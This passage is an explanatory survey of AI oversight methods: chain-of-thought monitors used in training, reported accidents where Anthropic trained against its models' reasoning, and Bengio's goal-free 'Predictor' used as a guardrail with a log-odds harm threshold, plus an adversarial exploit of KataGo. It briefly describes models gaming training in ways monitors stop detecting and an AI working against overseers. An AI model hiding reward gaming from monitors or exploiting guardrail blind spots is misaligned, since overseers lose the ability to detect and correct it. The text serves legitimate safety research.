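Light use of a monitor in training can still help. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the researchers optimised only a little. It is hard to know when to stop, because the monitor's verdicts don't reveal the failures it no longer detects. A developer could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for testing, but if the two monitors make similar mistakes, the second may miss the same failures.

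Developers need discipline to keep a monitor out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several times when Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning. Redwood warns that these accidents can hide how a model games its training, and that later models may inherit the habit if developers train them on the earlier model's reasoning.

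### A broad model without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 as one way to address the problem of untrustworthy generalists. It would be a broad model with no goals of its own, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. It could also serve as a guardrail, checking the actions other AI systems propose. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

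Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. Its core is a *Predictor*, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the available evidence. Two features are meant to keep it from acquiring goals:

- The training data separates facts from claims. If a web page says that a road is safe, the data records that someone wrote this, and whether the road really is safe remains a question for the Predictor to estimate. The Predictor can then learn how people argue and deceive without learning to do so itself.
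- Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Each update depends only on a fixed set of data and on the Predictor's starting assumptions.

To use the Predictor as a guardrail, separate code asks it how likely a specified harm is if an action goes ahead (p₁) and if the system does nothing (p₀). The code blocks the action if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a threshold α:

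log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

This rule depends on the relative increase in risk. An action that raised the probability of harm from 1% to about 9% would count the same as one that raised it from one in a million to one in 100,000, since the odds increase tenfold in both cases. An operator would therefore need to choose the harms and thresholds carefully to avoid blocking actions over tiny risks.

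Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster despite its own guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that such patterns of error are rare among possible Predictors and that nothing in training favours them.

The proof addresses the risk that the generalist might work against its overseers. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Most of the misses and false alarms measured in driving and robotics are errors of this last kind, so a Predictor could meet the proof's conditions and still fail to recognise that the traffic lights on a truck are cargo. The 2026 paper also specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method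 for doing it.

Detailed criticism from outside the project is hard to find. *AI Safety* (2026), which is broadly supportive, treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system. In its example, an AI agent proposes installing a software update, and the surrounding system compares the Predictor's estimates of benefit, harm and uncertainty with fixed limits before allowing the update. The paper describes Scientist AI and checks on the whole system as complementary.

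The Go results suggest a more serious objection. KataGo hadn't been trained to mislead anyone about its chances of winning, but its 99% confidence was still mistaken, and an opponent found that mistake and exploited it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the real program fell far short of it.

A Predictor might do better, because it is designed to be cautious when it has little evidence. It can also weigh several possible explanations before answering instead of answering immediately. This should be more reliable on unfamiliar cases, but there may not be time for it with a fast machine. By design, the Predictor's own training doesn't reward it for its effects on the world, but this doesn't prevent anyone from training a specialist on the Predictor's verdicts.
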